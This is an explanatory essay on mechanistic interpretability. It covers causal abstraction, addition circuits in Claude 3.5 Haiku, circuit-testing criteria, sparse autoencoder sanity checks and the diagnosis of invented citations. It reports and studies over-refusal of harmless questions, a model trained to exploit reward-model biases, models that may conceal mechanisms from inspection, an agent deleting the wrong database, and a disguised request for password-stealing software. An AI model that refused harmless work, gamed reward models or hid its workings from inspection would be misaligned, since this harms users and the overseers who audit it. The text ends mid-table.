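Marr's scheme doesn't fit neural networks perfectly because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions, they blur the line between algorithm and implementation. In network A, for instance, the weights 1 and −1 into u are both stored numbers and the step "subtract x₂ from x₁". In a conventional program, the instruction to subtract and the circuitry that carries it out are easier to separate.

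Sometimes researchers are missing a coarser description. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers who trained small networks to do it found different-looking circuits in different networks, and they disagreed about whether the networks had learned the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, at a more abstract level, the circuits all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. The paper attributes much of the earlier disagreement to comparing networks without distinguishing between levels of abstraction.

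### When is a coarse account true?

Every useful explanation of a large network leaves most of the network out. The difficulty is to tell a good summary from a plausible story. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a precise test. Take a detailed network L, a simpler causal model H and a rule τ that translates states of L into the terms of H. H is a true summary of L if, for every intervention i on L that corresponds to an intervention ω(i) on H,

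τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Changing the network and then translating the result into the summary's terms should give the same outcome as translating the change and making it in the summary.

A summary can leave out detail by ignoring some variables, by merging several variables into one, or by merging several values of a variable into one. Geiger and colleagues illustrate all three with a network they built by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes and computes whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two answers. To get from the network to this algorithm, they merge four neurons into one variable for the first pair and four others into one for the second. They merge each variable's values into "true" and "false", and ignore the remaining hidden neurons.

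Researchers test such a summary with **interchange interventions**, which extend activation patching to the summary. They run the network on one input, the source, and copy the values of the units under study into its run on another input, the base. They then make the matching swap in the summary and compare the resulting prediction with the network's output.

Consider two simple accounts of the hidden units in networks A and B:

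- **Distance account:** the hidden units hold the distance between the two numbers, and the output repeats it.
- **Comparison account:** the hidden units record which number is larger. The output is x₁ − x₂ if the record favors x₁, and x₂ − x₁ if it favors x₂.

Both accounts give the right answer on every input, so behavioral tests support them equally. If the base is (3, 1) and the source is (1, 4), copying the source's values, u = 0 and v = 3, into A's run on the base gives an output of 0 + 3 = 3. The distance account predicts 3, because that is the distance between 1 and 4. The comparison account predicts −2, because the copied record marks x₂ as the larger input, so the output becomes x₂ − x₁ = 1 − 3. In B, only u can be copied, and the output is 0 − 3 + 1 = −2.

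| Swap | Distance account | Comparison account | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From (1, 4) into (3, 1) | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| From (3, 1) into (1, 4) | 2 | −3 | 2 | 7 |

The distance account correctly predicts every such swap in A, so it is a true summary of that network, even though it leaves out which number was larger. It is not a true summary of B, because part of B's answer never passes through the hidden unit. The comparison account is wrong about A. For B, it predicts the output whenever x₂ is larger in the source, but hardly ever when x₁ is larger.

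Geiger and colleagues measure partial success by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the network and the summary give the same output. If the inputs are random and each number is larger half the time, the comparison account scores about 50% on B and close to 0% on A. Interventions can therefore reveal differences that ordinary tests miss, but they can also miss differences if the chosen inputs leave out relevant cases. A developer who chose only sources in which x₂ was larger would conclude that the comparison account describes B perfectly.

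If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and interchange intervention accuracy is just ordinary test accuracy. Behavioral testing is therefore a special case of testing a causal account. Geiger and colleagues describe a purely behavioral explanation as a causal model with only two variables, the input and the output. A mechanistic explanation adds variables in between, and each one adds predictions that can be wrong.

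Nobody should expect an exact match in a language model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that researchers who study large models in practice look for approximate abstractions. They then have to decide how close a match they need, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

Adding detail to a true summary does not always improve it. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that the crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. The vaguer explanation, that the target was red, is better. Similarly, "network A returned 2 because the numbers differ by 2" helps a reader predict the output for (7, 5), while "because the numbers were 3 and 1" does not.

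### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition lets us compare a model's behavior, internals and description of itself on a single task. Anthropic researchers built an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 and found two main parallel routes. One is approximate, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other is exact but covers only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair, which then activates features for sums ending in 5. Together the two routes favor 95.

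When the researchers then suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became what 9 + 9 would give. This is good evidence that the routes are separate. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict. The graph evidently leaves out something about how the model chooses the last digit.

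The researchers used a partly behavioural method to work out what each feature did. They ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature that depends on the sum produces diagonal stripes, and one that depends on the last digits produces a grid. This is much like testing a whole model on a systematic set of inputs, except that the researchers recorded the activity of one part of it.

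They also found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one citation, it helped the model predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who tested the model's arithmetic and its citations separately would have had little reason to connect the two.

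Finally, they asked the model how it had arrived at 95. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They also traced the answer it had given in that conversation and found the same two routes. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating descriptions in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process. In Marr's terms, the model's account is right at the computational level but wrong at the algorithmic level. Checking the stated steps wouldn't expose the mistake, because following them also gives 95.

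Behaviour can still help decide between the two accounts. A forgotten carry would produce 85. A slip in the approximate route could produce 85 or, just as easily, 105, which a forgotten carry can't explain. If the graph is right, we would expect some errors of ten in each direction on harder sums. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this sort of study, in which researchers look for behavioural signatures of a particular algorithm and map how a model fails in edge cases. It argues that the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic research is misleading, because researchers need behaviour to identify what needs explaining and then to rule out bad explanations. This extra evidence is valuable because several circuits can fit the same data.

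### The case for looking inside

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, criticize the "divide-and-conquer strategy" of explainable AI, in which researchers develop many separate tools, such as LIME, each designed to answer a narrow question for a particular audience. They accept that such tools are useful but think that no collection of them will explain how a system works as a whole. For that, they want researchers to study models as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into functional parts, locating each function and testing the result by experiment.

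Kästner and Crook illustrate the problem with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this, and that an attribution method that highlighted the label would not have explained it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand. The example is more persuasive about explaining faults than about detecting them, because anyone who thought of sticking a label on an apple could have found the problem without examining any neurons, just as anyone who tried (1, 3) could have found the fault in network A. Knowing about the neurons helps mainly by suggesting which tests to run.

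Their main case study, the curve detectors in InceptionV1, is more convincing. This circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Researchers concluded that early filters combine into lines and simple curves, which then combine into more complete curves. They used synthetic images to rule out that the neurons had just learned a fixed set of curved objects. Then they set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the algorithm they had described. The new network responded to images in much the same way as the original, which would be hard to achieve from a mistaken description.

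Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, which clarifies what behavioral evidence leaves open. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each stage. "Find how far each number exceeds the other, then add the results" is behaviorally faithful to both A and B, but explanatorily faithful only to A. They compare a model known only by its outputs to an oracle. We might trust an oracle because it has usually been right, but its track record doesn't show why it is right or when it will fail.

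### The case for staying at a higher level

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, that researchers should study AI models from the top down rather than starting with their individual parts. They regard large models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce patterns that no single part displays. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott favor representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

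They also doubt that a short, accurate explanation exists. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they suggest, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, so a simple explanation will leave out those cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare this with a driver who chooses one parking spot over the one beside it and can't say why, because the choice may have come from many small influences rather than a reason the driver could report.

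In their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott describe how DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit for one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the components they had identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this to show that individual components offer less insight than the organization of the whole.

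The argument about removed layers seems weak. Even without v, which is half of its mechanism, Network A still passes every test where x₁ is at least as large as x₂. If behaviour stays the same after a component is removed, the component may be unimportant, another component may have taken over its role, or the tests may not have needed it. The Chinchilla result is harder to dismiss, because a developer needs an explanation that still holds when somebody rephrases the question.

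The weather comparison is only partly apt. Geiger and colleagues make it too, and they agree that researchers need higher-level variables to make sense of so many small parts. But they say a major difference is that researchers can measure and change every variable in a neural network with perfect precision. An interpretability researcher can remove one part of a network and rerun it thousands of times in an afternoon, which a meteorologist can't do with a storm, and can use the results to check whether a proposed high-level variable is real.

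Williams and colleagues reply to the essay more directly. They say interpretability researchers can safely dismiss the charge of reductionism, because a mechanism can exist at any level and no level is uniquely mechanistic. A biologist may study an ecosystem, an organ or a molecule, and may treat the firing of a neuron as a basic step in one explanation but explain it by ion channels in another. Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that a network has a single correct decomposition. If sparse autoencoders of different sizes split a feature differently, both versions may be useful for different purposes. Anthropic's team has itself moved towards working at several levels of abstraction.

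On this broader view, much of the disagreement is about the word "mechanistic". Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability, even though its creators presented it as an alternative. It also meets both criteria that Barez and colleagues set, since it examines a model's internals and tests causal claims by changing those internals. Hendrycks and Hiscott want developers to study larger units within the model, not to rely on outputs alone.

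Their objection about edge cases therefore applies to their own proposal as well. A single direction for honesty compresses a model far more than a circuit does, and it will leave out more of the unusual cases. A finer explanation at least gives a developer details to check when the coarse one fails. In network A, "the hidden units hold the distance" is a true summary until v disappears, and a developer then has to examine the two units separately to see what went wrong.

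### Does a readable explanation always exist?

The objection about length is the most serious one. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts, describes a more general worry that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them may too, until they are of no use to anyone. The neuron counts in the previous section give this some support, since the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons for each token as the smallest. But the curve circuit shows that 50,000 parameters can sometimes carry out an algorithm that fits into a few sentences. A paragraph will almost certainly never explain a whole language model, but it may explain one behavior, and most developers who look inside a model have one behavior in mind.

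How much detail that paragraph needs depends on what the developer wants to do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers can only interpret a network at a chosen level of precision. A rough account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but guaranteeing that it will never take a certain action requires much more detail. An explanation at maximum precision would include a lot of noise. For the two small networks, "returns the distance" is enough for a user, but a developer who plans to delete a unit needs the formulas.

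They also describe two ways in which an accurate low-level explanation might fall short. First, we may not be able to derive the higher-level explanation from it, just as physicists are not sure that they can derive the laws of thermodynamics from particle physics. Second, mechanistic explanations concern models, while people mostly deal with systems built around models. If a system runs a model in a loop, gives it tools or combines it with other models, its behaviour may depend on interactions that an explanation of the model alone would not cover. For example, a perfect account of each agent in a team might not explain why the team failed.

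The whole argument rests on an unproven assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, it holds that people can understand most of the important behavior of systems such as neural networks, given enough time and good enough explanations. The alternative is that models rely heavily on "alien concepts", which affect their behavior but that no human could ever grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that people are only assuming there is a process they can follow, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say openly that they don't argue for this assumption. The addition circuit is mildly encouraging, because researchers could explain its unfamiliar method in terms of rough sums and last digits, even though the model's own description of it was wrong.

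## How can a developer tell whether a mechanistic explanation is true?

A mechanistic explanation can be clear and detailed but still wrong. Suppose a developer is given a circuit meant to explain why a chat model won't tell a user how to kill a frozen Linux process. The circuit consists of a few attention heads and neurons, all with sensible labels. Those labels aren't evidence that the model refuses because of this circuit. The developer needs tests that a false explanation would fail.

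### Testing a circuit by removing parts

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) defines a circuit as "a minimal subgraph of a model's computation graph that executes a specific task". Under this definition, a circuit must do the task by itself and contain nothing it doesn't need. The researchers who in 2022 found a circuit for completing a sentence with the right name also checked whether they had left anything out.

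Let s(M) be the whole model's score on a task, such as the average lead of "John" over "Matthew". Let s(C) be the score after a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit C. The symbol ∖ means "without", so M∖K is the model with a group of components K ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** |s(M) − s(C)| is small. The circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model.
- **Completeness:** |s(M∖K) − s(C∖K)| is small for every group K of components in the circuit. The model and the circuit respond to the same damage in the same way.
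- **Minimality:** for each component v in the circuit, there is some group K for which |s(C∖K) − s(C∖(K∪{v}))| is large. Every component makes a difference under at least some conditions.

Suppose unit a normally supplies "John", and unit b does so only when a is missing. The scores might look like this:

| Units removed | Whole model | Circuit with a only | Circuit with a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
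| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| a | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| b | 4 | – | 4 |
| a and b | 0 | – | 0 |

The circuit with only a is perfectly faithful, but it isn't complete. If it were, removing a would destroy the model's answer, but the model loses only a quarter of its lead. Adding b makes the circuit complete. The larger circuit is also minimal, because b affects the score once a is removed. If we added a third unit that never affected the score, the circuit would still be faithful and complete but no longer minimal.

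Faithfulness in this sense measures only behavior, and an average can hide errors if the circuit scores too high on some prompts and too low on others. Completeness is a stricter test, but a circuit of 26 components has about 67 million possible groups K, so researchers can only try a sample.

### When another component takes over

Unit b is an example of self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablation. Researchers found self-repair in the 2022 circuit when they ablated all the attention heads they thought were copying the right name to the output. The score fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over.

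Group ablations like this one can reveal backups, but they can't rule out further ones.

Models also run several mechanisms at once even when nothing has been ablated. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found parallel routes to the output in almost every prompt they investigated with attribution graphs. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, one route depends on features for Jordan and favors "basketball", while another responds to the word "sport" and favors sports in general.

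When parallel routes lead to the same answer, intervening on one component can make it look more important than it is. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to cater to known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One of these biases favored chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features that represented reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables", but the attribution graph showed that these features had contributed only weakly to the original answer. Most of the contribution came from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, which training had apparently connected directly to the word "chocolate".

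### When the substitute differs from the model

Attribution graphs describe a substitute for the model, in which transcoder features replace the MLPs, so their accuracy depends on how closely the substitute matches the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured this match in several ways in *Circuit Tracing*. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5%. Even so, when they ran the smaller model's substitute by itself, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. They had excluded easy prompts, where the original's confidence was above 80%, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text.

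In an attribution graph, error nodes correct for the differences between the substitute and the model, so the corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the model. Because the correction guarantees this agreement, it isn't evidence for the explanation.

A better test is to change a feature and compare the consequences. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and measured the effect on later ones. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so they are a useful guide to what to test next. The researchers also made matching changes in the substitute model and the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew from layer to layer. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations more accurately but were worse at predicting the size of these later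 effects, so a developer can't use low reconstruction error as a measure of faithfulness.

Making a graph easier to read can also make it less faithful. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The merged graph is much tidier, but the single-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the tidier graph omits it.

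Researchers then prune the graph, which removes more detail. In one example, a 236-node graph had a completeness score of 0.87, and a 27-node version scored 0.58. This score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from nodes that the graph explains, so it isn't the same as the completeness of a circuit. It still lets a reader see how much of the computation a simple diagram omits.

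Sometimes the error nodes cover the part a developer most wants to understand. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that someone had disguised by scrambling the request's spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what caused the refusal. Unusual inputs like this are often the ones that matter for safety, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to handle them badly.

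### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so a method that finds learned concepts should do much worse on it than on a trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on open research models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to predict which words would activate them.

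The trained and randomized versions of the largest model got similar scores, while the difference was clearer in the smallest model. The trained model's scores fell to about the level of guessing when it received fresh random noise in place of each word. The test therefore detects some kind of structure, but that structure doesn't have to come from training.

Much of what makes a feature easy to describe comes from the text. In one untrained model, a feature in layer 12 responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes, people or simulators. An untrained model can produce such a feature because it still turns the same word into similar activations each time. The feature is easy to describe, but it doesn't show what a model has learned to do with the word.

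Heap and colleagues partly address this by measuring how many different words activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if those features represented more abstract ideas. In the randomized models, most features stayed tied to one or a few words. They conclude that a high average score can't show that autoencoders find something real in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real there.

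Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. In some versions they fixed its feature directions at random values. In others they fixed the directions that determine when features activate, or let each feature direction move only slightly from a random starting point. These restricted autoencoders came close to ordinary ones on four common tests:

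| Test | Restricted autoencoders | Ordinary autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

None of the restricted autoencoders was random throughout, because training still adjusted the rest of each one and "slightly" allowed a direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees. This weakens the comparison a little. But if scores on the usual tests barely change when researchers prevent an autoencoder from freely learning its directions, passing those tests is poor evidence that it has found the directions the model itself uses.

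Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They stored 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A developer concerned about a behavior that seldom appears may be looking for rare features.

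Description scores can still be useful for comparisons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for neurons in a model built to keep few of them active, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. The difference suggests that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe, but a developer would have to intervene on them to learn what they do.

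### Many circuits for one behavior

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a behavior has only one circuit, as developers often imply when they speak of finding "the" circuit. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively on simple logical functions. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

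The researchers first looked for circuits that gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Many of these explanations contradict one another. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1, but not both. It could also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check passes. The two methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

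Méloux and colleagues also tried interchange interventions, which test those intermediate steps, but the results did not single out one algorithm. They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could represent each one's steps. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms had at least one. This kind of test could distinguish two accounts in the previous section because we had decided beforehand which units each account was about. A researcher who is free to search for the units has many more chances to find a match.

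The problem got worse with size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. A language model is far larger than these networks but also does far more, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

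These counts probably overstate the problem for a careful researcher. The 85 circuits passed a test of faithfulness but not of completeness, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring evidence that the excluded parts don't matter. Preferring the smallest circuit also rules out some candidates, although more than one remained in their experiments. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that in real language models, the same algorithms and types of component tend to recur across model sizes, even though the size of the circuit can change considerably during training. A developer may therefore have better grounds for trusting a general account of the algorithm than a precise list of its parts.

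Whether it matters that several explanations fit depends on what the developer wants to do with them. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but predict the same results. Similarly, any of the 85 circuits will do if a developer only wants to predict the model's answers, but the choice matters if the developer plans to delete a neuron that only some of the circuits include. The sensible next step is then to delete the neuron and check which explanations correctly predicted the effect.

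### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction depends on a rule for translating a network's activations into the variables of a simpler algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this rule can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that gives the right answers is a perfect summary of any network that also gives them. The proof's other main assumptions are that the network's activations differ for every input and that every possible output can be produced by some setting of the activations.

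If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough rule can identify the input from them. It can then run the algorithm itself and choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The swap succeeds on every input, even though the network has only supplied the data.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Their proposed algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. They trained a flexible, non-linear translation rule on Pythia models and tested it on new examples. The rule reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

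Most researchers allow only linear rules, which pick out directions in the activations. With that restriction, the algorithm came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. So the restriction helps a great deal, but it assumes that models store the relevant information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. When they don't, researchers using a linear rule could miss a real mechanism, but a more flexible rule could lead them to find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between linear and more flexible rules.

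Developers can still ask for the same analysis to be run on a copy of the model with random weights. If the explanation matches that copy just as well, its match with the trained model is no evidence that it is true. Developers can also ask for the simplest rule that works, since Sutter and colleagues found that simpler rules became sufficient as training progressed.

### How often does circuit tracing work?

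All these problems arise after researchers have found an explanation, and often they can't find one. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal, dates from March 2025 and applies to one method and one fairly small production model. They also say their successful case studies captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

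A common reason the graphs fail is that they treat attention patterns as given. When asked to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B. The graph mainly showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they can miss a cause when a model answers a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

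Longer outputs are even harder to explain because an attribution graph explains only one token. Even for a short prompt, that graph can have millions of connections before pruning. If a model writes 500 tokens, a developer has to decide which to trace. The graph for a late token treats everything the model has already written as input, so it may only trace that token to an earlier sentence, which then has to be traced separately.

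Tool use also complicates explanations because the causes of an action can be spread over several steps. Suppose an agent searches a company's files, reads a misleading document and deletes the wrong database. The document, the model's decision to run that search and the way it read the result all contributed to the deletion. A graph of the token that began the delete command would cover only the last step. A developer would probably do better to start with the log of the agent's actions and use circuit tracing only for one or two decisions that the log doesn't explain.

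### Proposals for better standards

Several papers from 2026 argue that researchers should say more exactly what their evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. They use refusal as an example:

| Kind of evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
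|---|---|---|
| Association: activations in a layer predict refusals | Researchers can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt | The change would have worked in that case | The change would work on other prompts |

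By this standard, many common claims go too far. A feature description that accurately predicts when the feature will activate establishes only an association. An ablation that changes the output shows an effect on the prompts tested, but it doesn't show that no other part of the model could produce the same effect. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they are considering and which rival explanations their evidence can't rule out. Knowing the remaining rival explanations would be especially useful to developers, and papers could often list them in a sentence.

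*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current features fall short. Changing a feature often affects several behaviors at once, the change may work on one input but not on a similar one, and several features may seem to control the same behavior.

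Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine wording, but every doctor in the sample is a man. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased model, or it might respond to men, which would not. Testing a sentence about a female doctor could settle the question, but more sentences about male doctors can't.

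For the Linux refusal, a falsifiable claim might be that the model refuses because a certain feature represents "kill" as a threat of violence. If so, suppressing the feature should make the model answer this question and similar ones about killing browser tabs, but the model should still refuse real threats. If the model also refuses when the user writes "stop" instead and the feature stays inactive, the explanation is at best incomplete. The developer should write down these predictions before running the tests, because any result is easy to rationalize afterwards.

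Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic followed good practice by labeling and grouping features before measuring the effects of changing them. But Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, acknowledge that they usually changed whole groups of features, tried the change at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. This method can confirm that a group pushes the output in the expected direction, but it is a weak test of the detailed connections in a graph.

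Reproducibility has improved, as researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the attribution-graph work and published the results on Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. Replication guards against one team's mistakes but not against a flaw in the method all the teams share, which is one reason to use several kinds of test. Barez and colleagues propose a common protocol for evaluating mechanistic claims along five dimensions. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

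### What exactly has the developer shown?

The easiest claim to support is that a component matters. If ablating a neuron lowers the refusal rate on harmless Linux questions, and ablating randomly chosen neurons of similar strength doesn't, then the neuron matters for those questions, even if its label is wrong.

To count as the model's actual mechanism, an explanation has to predict what happens when the developer changes its intermediate steps, including on prompts that weren't used to find it. It also has to do better than rival explanations, and the same analysis should fail on a network with random weights. Even then, the claim holds only at a certain level of detail. In the Dallas circuit, for example, the evidence for the Texas step was stronger than the evidence for the rest of the graph.

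A developer who has found one mechanism can't easily rule out others. Another might be a backup that stays inactive until the first is ablated, sit inside an error node, or respond only to a phrase that nobody has tried. When Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems. In the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the rhyme or their transcoder had missed the features.

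A simple calculation shows why finding nothing may not be very reassuring. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and has a method that would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

If a method would find it 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Nobody knows the real detection rate for a mechanism that researchers have never seen, and the rate may be lower if training has taught the model to conceal the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues therefore say that concern should fall only very modestly when their method finds no problems.

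A developer can be more confident in a narrower claim. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmless requests, and ablating a circuit reduces the refusals to 2 without damaging the model's other answers, then the rest of the model is rarely enough to produce refusals on those requests without the circuit. The 2 remaining refusals are worth examining, and the result doesn't cover requests the developer didn't test.

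## What faults have developers diagnosed by examining model internals?

Developers usually examine a model's internals to find out why something went wrong, such as why the model invented a citation or attacked a stranger's server. The published cases differ greatly in how much the internals contributed to the diagnosis. In some, researchers turned the fault on or off by intervening on the internals, while in others the internal evidence was weak and accompanied by a lot of ordinary investigation.

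### Invented answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name one. Lindsey and colleagues, including Batson, wanted to know why it guessed in one case and declined in the other.

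Training on ordinary text encourages guessing. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside any chat, the model completed it with "pickleball", though it had no information about anyone by that name. Later training teaches the model to decline such questions when it acts as an assistant. The researchers therefore looked for a mechanism that suppresses the guess, and for a way that mechanism could fail.

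Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that lead the model to begin its reply with an apology. Other features, active in almost any chat, switch this group on, so the model declines to answer by default. Unfamiliar names strengthen the effect. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model answer "Basketball".

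A simplified formula shows how this can go wrong:

r = ReLU(1 + n − k)

Here r is the strength of the "can't answer" features, 1 is their default level, n is the contribution of an unfamiliar name, and k is the strength of the "known" features. Suppose the model declines whenever r is above 0.5. With made-up numbers, Batkin might have n = 0.5 and k = 0, so r = 1.5 and the model declines. Jordan might have n = 0 and k = 2, so r = 0 and the model answers. Karpathy might have n = 0 and k = 0.8, so r = 0.2 and the model also answers. But the user asked about a paper, and k largely reflects whether the model recognizes the name.

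The real activations fit this account. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. The researchers then changed the features directly:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
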